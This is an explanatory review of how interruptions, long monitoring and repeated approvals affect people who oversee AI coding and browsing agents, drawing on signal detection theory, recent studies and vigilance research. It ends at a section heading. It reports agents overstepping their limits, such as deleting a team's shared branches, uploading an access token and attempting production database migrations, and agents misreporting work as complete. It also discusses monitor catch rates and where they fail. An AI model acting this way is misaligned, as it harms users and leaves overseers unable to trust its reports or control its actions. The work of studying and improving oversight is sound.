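# How interruptions, long monitoring and repeated approvals affect people who oversee AI agents

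## What reviewers of AI agents do and how their accuracy is measured

An AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that plans a task and carries it out with tools. It can run commands, edit files, send messages and spend money on someone's behalf. Agents make mistakes, some of them irreversible, so people who use agents often have a reviewer who can object to what the agent does. The reviewer may approve an action before it happens, watch the agent while it works, or check the result afterwards. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk.

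Long watches, constant requests and interruptions all make it harder for reviewers to pay attention. Psychologists have measured these effects for decades, mostly in jobs that don't involve AI. Their results may not apply to people who review AI agents, because a nurse who loses their place on a drug chart is doing a different task from a programmer who approves forty requests in a morning. Understanding what tires reviewers therefore starts with what they do and what counts as doing it well.

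### One coding task under three kinds of review

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in a company's payment software and then clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent reads the code, edits two files and runs the tests. Then it lists the remote branches, which are stored on a server the whole team shares, and issues a command to delete those whose names match a pattern. The developer had meant only the branches on their own machine.

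The deletion is based on a real case described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's incident log also records one agent uploading an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and another attempting migrations against a production database.

**Approval request.** The agent stops before running the delete command and asks for approval. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the developer sees a short description of the action, the command itself and the question "Do you want to proceed?" They can approve the command, approve it and not be asked again about similar commands, or refuse. File edits and most other shell commands also require approval, but reading a file does not. The command stays on the screen until the developer answers, and they can take as long as they like, but the agent's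 work determines when the requests come and how many there are. The prompt may not show whose branches would be deleted, which the developer needs to know to decide correctly.

If the developer wrongly approves the deletion, the agent deletes the branches at once. Wrongly choosing "don't ask again" can do more damage, because for shell commands Claude Code saves that answer as a rule for future sessions in the same project. Wrongly refusing does little harm. If the developer types a reason, the agent takes it into account and continues; otherwise it stops and waits.

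Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have used an automated classifier to check actions by default, rather than asking the user to approve them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Manual requests return after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Users can still choose manual approval, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

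In live monitoring, the agent works at its own pace while the developer reads a running log. For Copilot, the agent of the code-hosting company GitHub, the log contains the agent's reasoning and the tools it uses, according to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*. The developer can scroll back through the log, but can prevent a deletion only until the command has run. A corrective message takes effect after the agent finishes its current tool call, which is too late if that call is the deletion. A stop button ends the session but doesn't remove anything the agent has already sent to the shared server. A few seconds' hesitation can therefore have the same result as not noticing the command.

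Stopping an agent needlessly can also waste work. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), one developer said that an agent redirected halfway doesn't get back on track, so they had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. The paper draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, who rarely watched agents in real time. Most never checked an agent's reasoning and instead noticed trouble from rough signs, such as an unusually long run. The developers mostly gave their agents small, quick tasks, and 12 of them worked for one company. Agents now run for hours on large tasks, so the interviews are weak evidence of how much people monitor agents in real time today.

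In an **audit**, the agent has finished its work and submitted a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a person must accept before they become part of the main code. The reviewer compares the old code with the new, can follow a link to the session log, and works at their own pace. The evidence doesn't change, so they can reread it, run the program, or take a break.

If the reviewer notices a fault in the payment fix, correcting it takes another round of work, which isn't trivial. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had to re-read the code after every correction, since the agent might have changed something elsewhere. If the reviewer misses the fault, it goes into the payment software. In either case, the audit comes too late to save the branches, because it can prevent harm only from changes that take effect after it. The pull request need not mention the deletion, and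 a reviewer who reads only the code changes will never learn of it.

Keeping evidence in view also doesn't ensure that anyone reads it. One of the 17 developers read and approved every line. Others treated passing tests or a sensible-looking plan as good enough.

In practice, the forms of review are mixed. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* describes an audit that includes an approval request. By default, certain automated workflows, which may have access to secrets, don't run on the agent's changes until a person clicks to allow them. Where a project requires approvals, approval from the developer whom Copilot asks for a review doesn't count, so a second person has to review the changes.

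Writers on oversight often use other names. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a human as "in the loop" when approving each decision, "on the loop" when monitoring and stepping in on exceptions, and "over the loop" when setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance. The first two match approval requests and live monitoring fairly well. The third is broader than an audit, which concerns a particular piece of work.

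Each form of review resembles the tasks in a different body of experiments, so a finding about one form may not hold for another. Live monitoring is closest to laboratory watch-keeping, where signals appear at times the watcher doesn't control and soon pass. An audit is more like a radiologist's work through a stack of scans. An approval request is most like a security warning that appears while someone is trying to do something else.

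### Why the approval rate is not a measure of accuracy

Reviewers' approval rate is the easiest thing to measure, but a very high rate does not prove that they are approving actions without reading them.

A reviewer's approval rate alone does not measure their accuracy. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and 10 of them are dangerous. A reviewer who refuses only those 10 approves 99%, one percentage point less than someone who approves everything without reading it. A reviewer who approves 97% has refused 30 actions, which might include all 10 dangerous ones or none of them.

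The example is plausible, since users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic sees this high rate as a sign that many people click reflexively, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Anthropic may well be right about the reflexive clicking, but it needs other evidence to show it, because careful reviewers would also approve most safe commands.

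Ordinary use seldom reveals a reviewer's catch rate, the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer stops. Calculating it requires knowing which actions were dangerous, independently of what the reviewer decided. This is hard to know in ordinary use because a dangerous action that gets through without visible damage looks just like a safe one.

One way to measure a reviewer's accuracy is to go back over real sessions and label the bad actions. Anthropic did this to test its classifier and found 52 cases in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The classifier missed 17% of them, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also over-represents dangers that people notice, because it excludes actions that nobody objected to.

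The other way to measure reviewers' accuracy is to plant a known bad case. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Planting bad cases can be difficult. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) wanted errors in an AI's draft to test how well people check it. When they instructed the model to state a falsehood, it refused and sometimes explained why, which revealed that the error was meant to be planted. They had to insert the errors with code afterwards.

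*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists ("there is a stop button") with studies that test whether overseers detect bad outputs. Checklists are cheap but may certify oversight that doesn't work. Testing overseers takes money, expertise and agreement on what counts as a bad output, which the paper notes is often missing for fairness. It is easier to agree on whether an agent should have deleted a branch, though that still depends on what the user had authorised.

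### Signal detection theory

A catch rate alone isn't enough to measure accuracy, because a reviewer who refuses every request catches every dangerous action but is useless. Peh and colleagues make the same point about tests, where scoring only the errors that people catch rewards suspicion. Measuring accuracy therefore also requires the false alarm rate, which is the share of acceptable actions that the reviewer wrongly stops. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for experiments on the senses, uses both rates to measure separately how well a person can tell good from bad and how ready they are to object. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied the theory to people who oversee AI.

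Each action gives the reviewer an impression of danger, which falls somewhere on a line from low to high. Safe actions mostly fall toward the low end and dangerous ones toward the high end, but the two groups overlap. For example, deleting one's own scratch branch can look as alarming as deleting a colleague's. The reviewer sets a threshold on the line and objects to any action above it. Because the groups overlap, every threshold lets through some dangerous actions, stops some safe ones, or does both.

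In its simplest form the theory treats each group as a bell curve, a normal distribution, and gives both curves the same width. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold measured from the midpoint between the peaks. A higher c means that the reviewer wants more evidence and objects less often. With H for the catch rate and F for the false alarm rate,

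d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

where z is the inverse of the normal distribution. It turns a share into a number of standard deviations: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The first formula is less mysterious than it looks. If the reviewer catches 84% of dangerous actions, the threshold must lie one standard deviation below the dangerous peak. If 16% of safe actions set off an objection, it must lie one standard deviation above the safe peak. Add the two distances and the peaks are two apart.

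That reviewer has d′ = 2 and c = 0. Of the 1,000 actions, they stop on average 8.4 of the 10 dangerous ones and about 157 of the 990 safe ones. Their catch rate could fall to 69% in at least two ways.

| Reviewer | d′ | c | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Safe actions stopped | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 157 | 83% |
| Wants more evidence | 2 | 0.5 | 69% | 7% | 66 | 93% |
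| Tells good from bad less well | 1.5 | 0.25 | 69% | 16% | 157 | 84% |

In the middle row, the reviewer distinguishes good actions from bad as well as before but objects less readily. In the bottom row, dangerous actions look more like safe ones than they did, and the reviewer objects to the same share of safe actions as before. (The value of c rises to 0.25 there only because the midpoint has shifted. Had c stayed at 0, the catch rate would be 77% and false alarms would rise to about 224.) The approval rate, in the last column, rises nine points in the middle row and hardly changes in the bottom row, although the reviewer misses the same number of dangerous actions in both.

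The two failures call for different remedies. A reviewer whose criterion (c) has risen may have learned that objections cause delay and are nearly always unfounded. Some rise can be sensible when bad actions are rare. If c has risen too far, the remedy is to change the reviewer's expectations and the consequences of objecting, for instance by making refusals quick and free of blame, rather than to train the reviewer to recognise dangerous commands.

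Urging reviewers to be more careful when their d′ has fallen is a mistake, because they can get back to catching 84% only by objecting to far more actions overall. At d′ = 1.5, false alarms would nearly double, to about 305. The reviewers need better evidence, more time to read it, more expertise or some rest. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the job into three steps: the relevant cue has to be available to the overseer, who has to notice it and then interpret it correctly. If the approval request doesn't show who owns the branches, every reviewer will have a low d′ for that action, however rested they are.

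The same formulas apply to automated checks, where the catch rate alone can mislead. The fast first stage of Anthropic's classifier caught about 93% of 52 dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding a slower second stage, which re-examines whatever the first flags, lowered the catch rate to 83% and the false alarm rate to 0.4%. The full system is better at telling dangerous actions from ordinary ones (d′ rises from about 2.9 to 3.6) but has a much higher threshold for blocking an action (c rises from roughly zero to 0.85). Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed dangerous action would do.

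Both measures are unreliable when there are few cases. With ten dangerous actions, the gap between 84% and 69% is only one or two catches, which can easily happen by chance. By the usual statistical conventions, telling those two rates apart reliably takes roughly 120 known dangerous actions in each condition. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% are also a problem because they make z infinite. Peh and colleagues use a standard correction that adds half a case to the catches and one case to the total, so ten catches out of ten count as about 95%.

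Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that people in classic watch-keeping experiments raise very few false alarms. A false alarm rate that starts near zero has no room to fall, so when the catch rate drops, a rise in c looks just like a loss of sensitivity. Researchers have often attributed the drop to a loss of sensitivity when their data couldn't distinguish between the two. Similarly, the study with paid testers gives a catch rate for dangerous commands, but Anthropic published no matching false alarm rate for the testers, so nobody can tell whether those who approved the command failed to see the danger or saw something odd and let it go.

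Several things can lower a reviewer's catch rate, and they may affect different measures of accuracy. Even a fresh reviewer may lack the information or expertise to recognise a dangerous action, or may trust the agent too readily. Detection can decline during a single period of monitoring, sometimes within minutes, and long shifts can add further fatigue. When dangerous actions are rare, even rested reviewers can become less willing to object. Reviewers may also check the hundredth approval request less carefully than the first. Interruptions and switching between several agents can make them lose their place in the evidence. People who moderate online content face many of these conditions at once, often while viewing distressing material.

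## What reviewers miss before fatigue sets in

Reviewers miss a lot even when they have just started, so fatigue may not be why someone misses a dangerous action at the end of a long shift. In recent experiments on checking AI output, most of them about an hour long, participants usually caught around half of the faults, and often fewer. Fatigue and interruptions can only lower that rate, so a catch rate from tired reviewers means little without the rate for the same people when fresh.

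### Faults that pass the tests

Some faults leave no sign that anything is wrong. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies incidents involving agents, describes one at Lovable, a service that builds applications from written requests. Its agent wrote a login check with the logic backwards, which locked out legitimate users and let in everyone else. Nothing in the build or publishing process caught the mistake. More than 170 applications went live with it, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

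In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted faults of this kind. Each of their 36 participants had a coding agent write six short Python functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, one function was correct, one had a visible fault that made the automated checks fail, and one had a silent fault that the checks didn't detect. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, and they decided when the work was ready.

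In one task the agent had to total members' charges, and the faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal the error, but a reviewer could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund and checking whether the total came to zero.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent faults with usable results, or 39%. Nine of 12 people resolved the refund fault, but only one of 12 resolved a fault that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable, so the overall rate depends heavily on which faults the researchers planted.

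The 43 misses were mostly not cases of people doing nothing:

| How far the participant got | Misses |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Added general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

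In more than half the misses, the person did check, but in a way that was unlikely to reveal the fault. Activity was a poor guide to how carefully people checked. Participants who resolved a fault spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably distinguish the two groups.

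Relying on tests is common outside the laboratory too. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said that test results are easier to review than code. Another would happily treat the code as a black box if people took full responsibility for the test cases. This position is coherent, but it moves the difficulty to writing the tests, and a silent fault is by definition one that the test writers didn't anticipate.

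The developers also took shortcuts such as skimming function names and change summaries, or having the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through the program. They tended to trust the agent when they were working on something unfamiliar. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer when they agreed, though both agents could have made the same mistake. Dhanorkar and colleagues see these habits as necessary adaptations to the volume of work rather than laziness. They are probably right, though interviews can't show how many faults each shortcut lets through.

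### Confidence and detection

Participants who missed a silent fault were usually confident in the finished code, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 misses (79%). Even after they saw their first-round results, their confidence in the second round was only slightly lower for faults they missed (3.94 on average) than for faults they resolved (4.22). Asking reviewers whether they are sure would therefore filter out very few bad approvals.

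Ratings of thoroughness were a little more useful. Sixteen participants caught one silent fault and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the one they caught. The comparison works only within one person, because people who generally gave themselves high ratings weren't more careful than others.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali et al., 2026) found the same gap between confidence and detection in a larger experiment. In it, 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true of a function's result. Each programmer saw only ten, because people in a pilot had begun to lose attention after that. They accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

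The programmers caught 49% of the bad assertions and wrongly flagged 26% of the good ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.6, which means they could barely tell good assertions from bad, and a c of about 0.3, which means they leaned towards accepting.

In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts scored teaching videos and then checked an AI system's scores, some of which the researchers had altered. If low agreement ratings count as objections, the experts caught 44% of the altered scores with a false alarm rate of 10%, so d′ was about 1.1 and c about 0.7. They were better than the programmers at telling good output from bad, but less willing to object. If c had been zero, the experts would have caught about 71% of errors with 29% false alarms, and the programmers 62% with 38% false alarms. These figures are rough because they pool many people and items. The experts caught 29% of scores that were off by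 two points and 55% of those off by four.

Catching a fault also takes longer than missing one. Dissanayake's participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the difference must be time spent repairing the code, which people who missed the fault didn't do. Kaufman and Murali's programmers had nothing to repair, and the gap was smaller. They took 123 seconds to reject an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to accept one. People may stay longer because they have already noticed something odd, so a compulsory delay might not improve accuracy.

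### Clearer records of what the agent did

A better display should help if reviewers miss faults because the evidence is hard to find. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that carries out tasks in a web browser and records its steps in text and screenshots.

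The first study used the existing display, which participants found wordy and repetitive. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. Most often, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. This happened six times. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. But participants were running three tasks at once, so divided attention may account for some of the errors.

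In the second study, participants judged finished answers one at a time, with the help of three kinds of summary:

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's actions | 39% | 7.1 minutes |
| Written answer linked to evidence | 52% | 4.9 minutes |
| List of requirements and of assumptions the agent had made | 65% | 9.0 minutes |

The list did best, but each summary was tested on a different set of tasks, so the list's tasks may have been easier. Participants' explanations are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. Dhanorkar's developers reasoned similarly when they treated a good plan as proof of good work, but reviewers can't tell from a sensible plan whether the agent misread a price while carrying it out.

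The third study put the list of requirements and assumptions into the full record, with links to the relevant steps and screenshots, and compared this version with the original display. This time the researchers balanced the tasks between the two displays. Participants found errors faster with the new version, in 230 seconds instead of 271, but overall accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%. When participants wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence rose from 3.64 to 4.82 out of 7. With so few participants, all of these estimates are uncertain, and only the rise in confidence is distinguishable from no effect, and only narrowly.

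The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the small gain in accuracy didn't come from catching more errors. It came entirely from accepting two correct answers that people had rejected with the original display.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that green ticks in the new display may have made participants too confident. The researchers wrote the display's annotations by hand but followed the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as complete still got a tick. Participants were also free to search the web and do the task themselves, which could have hidden a real difference between the displays.

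Written explanations carry a similar risk. Kaufman and Murali found that comments describing an assertion did not improve programmers' accuracy overall. Comments that left out part of what the assertion required led to worse judgements than exact comments did, and made programmers more confident than they were with no comment. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that users currently have to rely on the agent's report, which may be inaccurate, or inspect the record themselves. A tidier report doesn't solve this problem, but evidence from outside the agent might, such as the aquarium's own price page or a test someone else wrote.

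### The effect of a recent failure

An obvious mistake might make people more careful. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants resolved 12 of 24 silent faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the silent fault. This doesn't establish that a single success is enough to make people relax.

The evidence is too weak to support that. The 11 cases came from six people, and the result only just passed the usual test of significance (p = 0.046) in a study that made many comparisons. The paper's counts are also slightly inconsistent, because the two groups contain 13 catches, while its overall rate for silent faults after a visible failure implies 14. That overall rate was 40%, compared with 39% for silent faults that came before the visible failure in the same round. The gap between the two groups remained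 after adjusting for task difficulty, so the idea, which Dissanayake and colleagues call suggestive, deserves a proper test.

The improvement between rounds is better supported. Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent faults in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). About 91% did extra checks in both rounds, but they were much better at recognising the fault in the second. Because they improved later in the session, tiredness is unlikely to be the main reason for the misses, although practice could have hidden some of its effect.

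The researchers had shown participants their first-round results, and one participant said this made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. Reviewers at work rarely get such prompt feedback or know that someone has planted a fault, so the first-round figure may be closer to ordinary use.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

In the studies so far, participants mostly judged finished work. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied something closer to live monitoring. The researchers built 16 websites, each with one "dark pattern", a design that manipulates users into a choice they might not otherwise make. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and supervised eight more by watching recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. Letting the video play counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as refusal.

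People supervising the agent avoided the manipulation more often in ten of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. (Tang and colleagues count 14 improvements, but the four ties were already at 100%.) Much of the credit belongs to Operator. When the researchers tested it without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five say the most about human judgement:

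| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful option selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seemed compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Each figure comes from about 11 people, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The first two differences are large, and supervision probably helped there. But participants often avoided a manipulation without identifying it, because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. They may have become more willing to object rather than better at spotting manipulation. Every website contained a manipulation, so the study can't show how often the same caution would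 have stopped a harmless task.

Supervision also narrowed what people looked at. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. One participant said of the products the agent hadn't chosen, "I did not even see other ones." Eight people said they switched between the agent's written plan and its actions on screen, and often missed actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

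### Which misses rest could prevent

None of these experiments compared rested reviewers with tired ones, but the 43 misses in Dissanayake's study give some idea of how much rest could help. Rest might have helped the six who ran only the required checks and the five who had evidence of the fault but misread it. They account for about a quarter of the misses, which is probably an overestimate of what rest could prevent, since a beginner can misread a result when wide awake and one participant put in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes.

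In another 28 misses, participants did extra checks that were too general or aimed at the wrong problem. More skill would help them know what to test, and so would a list of the requirements that the existing tests don't cover. In the last four, participants recognised the fault but couldn't repair it. That is mainly a matter of skill, although recognising the fault would have been enough for a reviewer who only had to reject the work.

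The evidence on how much skill helps is mixed. In Dissanayake's study, beginners resolved 17% of silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no difference. Kaufman and Murali found no relationship between accuracy and programming experience, or even experience writing assertions. Expertise may matter more when people can run the code and devise their own tests than when they have to judge a single line by reading it.

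Being rested and skilled doesn't help a reviewer who lacks the evidence, for example when an agent records an estimated price as a fact. Checkpoints during a long task could reveal such assumptions earlier, but only if the agent discloses them.

Catch rates can fall further as approval requests accumulate, and rest or a lighter workload may recover some of that loss. A team could find out how much by giving its reviewers similarly difficult cases with planted faults at the start and end of a shift. Faults they miss equally often at both times need a remedy other than rest or a lighter workload.

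## How detection changes during a spell of monitoring

People who watch for rare signals usually detect fewer of them as the watch goes on, and most of the decline comes in the first half-hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. It can appear within minutes and a short rest can reverse it, unlike the tiredness of a long working day.

Researchers have found the decrement in many laboratory experiments. But in a study of 360 experts reading mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) in English clinics, late in a session the experts found cancers about as often as they had early on and raised fewer false alarms. Reviewers of AI agents could follow either pattern, depending on why detection declines in the laboratory.

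### Mackworth's clock

In the Second World War, British radar operators searched for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. Although they were well trained and had good reason to try hard, they missed more submarines as the watch went on, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a book from the US National Research Council. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

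Mackworth imitated the radar screen with a clock. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a six-inch pointer that moved around a blank white face in equal steps, one per second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in a hundred movements, the pointer jumped two steps instead of one, and the participant had to report it. A double jump left no trace, so a participant who looked away at that moment could not detect it afterwards.

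Participants watched for one hour, for two hours, or for two half-hours with a half-hour break in between. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour, then declined more slowly over the remaining hour and a half. People who took the break recovered completely.

In another condition, participants waited for a telephone call while they watched. Waiting made them perform worse overall, but when the call came after an hour, their detections rose sharply. *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the research by Klein and Feltmate (2025), reports that feedback on performance also reduced or removed the decline.

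Klein and Feltmate add that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, but the warning that failed was one participants heard in advance. A second display showed an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour, and participants knew to be on high alert and expect more signals then. The telephone message also encouraged them to try harder, and the experiment can't separate the effect of what the caller said from the effect of the telephone ringing. Still, telling people beforehand to concentrate later doesn't seem to help much.

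Very short interruptions can also help. In another early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people watched for double jumps and pressed a button whenever a light flashed. Without interruptions, they detected fewer jumps and responded to the light more slowly as time passed. A 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both effects.

Later experiments mostly found the same curve as Mackworth, with detection falling steeply at first and then levelling off. The decline is typically complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. It is faster when the task is harder. In one hard task that Skinner and Giesbrecht describe, most images stay on the screen for 0.8 seconds and the targets for 1.12 seconds, and detection drops within three minutes.

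The true curve may be steeper still. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies and criticized vigilance researchers for often averaging detections over 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the period when performance changes fastest. Few had properly measured how well participants could detect the signal before the watch began.

### Weaker perception, a stricter criterion or not looking

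A person who detects fewer signals may be worse at telling them apart from other events (a lower d′) or may want more evidence before reporting a signal (a higher c). They may also have stopped looking for part of the time.

Two papers published in 1963 reached opposite conclusions about whether d′ falls during monitoring. Broadbent and Gregory used confidence ratings to estimate d′ and concluded that it held steady while the criterion became stricter. J. Mackworth and Taylor had people watch for a brief pause in a smoothly moving clock hand and found that d′ fell, even in a forced-choice version of the task, where people have to pick an answer and their readiness to report makes no difference.

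Detections did not decline in Broadbent and Gregory's first study, so there was no decrement to explain. In 1965 they ran another, with a flash every 3.5 seconds and an occasional brighter flash as the signal, and again found no fall in d′.

The pace of events seemed to explain the disagreement. J. Mackworth found that d′ for brighter flashes fell when the ordinary flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly. Parasuraman then proposed that sensitivity declines only when events come fast and people have to compare each one with a standard held in memory. He tested this with two listening tasks, each run at 15 and 30 sounds per minute. In one, people listened for a tone inside a burst of noise, which they could detect without remembering earlier sounds. In the other, they listened for a tone slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember the usual loudness. Hits and false alarms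 fell in all four conditions, but d′ fell only for the remembered comparison at the fast rate.

A 1995 analysis by See and colleagues contradicted this rule. It combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity declined in most conditions, by 0.71 standard deviations on average. Some of the largest declines were in slow tasks that didn't require people to compare what they saw or heard with something held in memory, though only seven conditions of that kind used simple sights or sounds.

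The third possibility, not looking, is easy to mistake for the other two. Jerison and Pickett suggested in 1963 that watchers keep deciding whether to attend to the display at all. Suppose a reviewer who catches 84% of dangerous actions, with 16% false alarms, starts to skip one action in five and lets it pass:

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every action | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
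| Reads four actions in five | 67% | 13% | 1.6 | 0.35 |

The formulas now show a loss of sensitivity and a stricter criterion, although the reviewer judges every action they read exactly as before.

Thomson and colleagues objected that many experiments produce too few false alarms for researchers to distinguish falling sensitivity from a stricter criterion. To get around this, they asked people to pick out the names of four-legged animals from a stream of words. For one group, some of the other words were animals without four legs, which are easier to mistake for targets. Sensitivity seemed to decline when the analysis included every word. When it included only the targets and the other animals, sensitivity didn't change, but the criterion still became stricter.

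Thomson and colleagues concluded that the evidence for sensitivity loss was very weak. Klein and Feltmate accept that near-zero false alarm rates and lapses of attention can each make sensitivity seem to fall when it hasn't, but they think it is unjustified to rule out a real loss for every kind of task. They point out that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the vigilance literature.

Researchers have more recently tried to separate the three causes by varying the signal's strength. If people miss very obvious signals, they probably weren't looking. The first study to do this found falling sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. Later studies found good evidence only for the stricter criterion and the lapses, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025).

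A stricter criterion is therefore the best-supported explanation, and lapses are probably second. Sensitivity may well fall in fast tasks that rely on memory, but not necessarily by much. In Swets's review of the experiments of the 1970s, significant falls in d′ were around 20%. A fall of that size would lower the catch rate from 84% to 79% for a reviewer who starts at d′ = 2 with a neutral criterion.

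A stricter criterion can also be reasonable. Practice sessions usually contain far more signals than the watch that follows, so participants begin the watch expecting too many. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 studies in which people at first reported more signals than there were, then gradually brought their reports into line with the true number. Some of the classic decrement may therefore come from how experimenters train participants. A reviewer who has just finished a training course full of dangerous commands could adjust in the same way.

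### Overload and underload

Theories of why detection gets worse during monitoring mostly fall into two groups. According to overload theories, watching is hard work that uses up a limited mental resource faster than people can restore it. According to underload theories, watching is monotonous, so people become less alert and their attention drifts.

More frequent events usually make the decline in detection worse, even when researchers keep the proportion of signals the same. This is hard to explain with underload theories, because more frequent events should make a task less monotonous.

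Rest is another problem for them. Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, had 266 students watch ovals flash up every 1.2 seconds and press a key when one appeared slightly further from the centre than usual. After nearly two minutes, a third of the students rested while a countdown told them how long they had left. Another third switched to looking for a letter, and the others carried on. About 1.8 minutes later, they all did the oval task again:

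| Interruption | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.915 | 0.931 | 18 ms slower |
| Searching for a letter | 0.910 | 0.886 | 33 ms slower |
| No interruption | 0.908 | 0.883 | 70 ms slower |

Only rest protected people's sensitivity, even though resting meant watching a countdown, which is hardly more exciting than looking for a letter. Changing tasks didn't protect sensitivity, although it slowed people down less than carrying on did. The sensitivity measure was A′ rather than d′. Klein and Feltmate describe simulations showing that A′ can drop when only the criterion has moved, so the students may have become less willing to respond rather than less able to see the difference. The whole task also took under five minutes, far less than an afternoon spent reading an agent's log.

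Results from complicated displays don't consistently fit overload theories, which predict that performance declines more when people have more to monitor. Adams and colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources at once, any of which could produce a signal at any moment. Participants missed some signals throughout, but their performance declined little or not at all over several hours. Jerison, however, found a much larger and earlier decline when people watched three clocks instead of one.

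A third theory is that people keep weighing whether the task is worth their attention and turn to something else when they decide it isn't. This predicts that someone doing two jobs at once may get better at one while getting worse at the other.

Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, looked for these patterns in 123 people who responded to targets while steering in a driving simulator for about 12 minutes. Different measures of performance began to decline at different times, especially when the targets came quickly. Rann and Almor conclude that overload, underload and weighing up all play a part, but their results don't clearly distinguish between the theories. Everyone also practised the target task alone before doing both together, so the study can't show how much the second task added to the decline. The findings still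 matter for anyone who watches an agent while doing other work, because one measure of performance can hold steady while another is already getting worse.

### Two studies of mammogram readers

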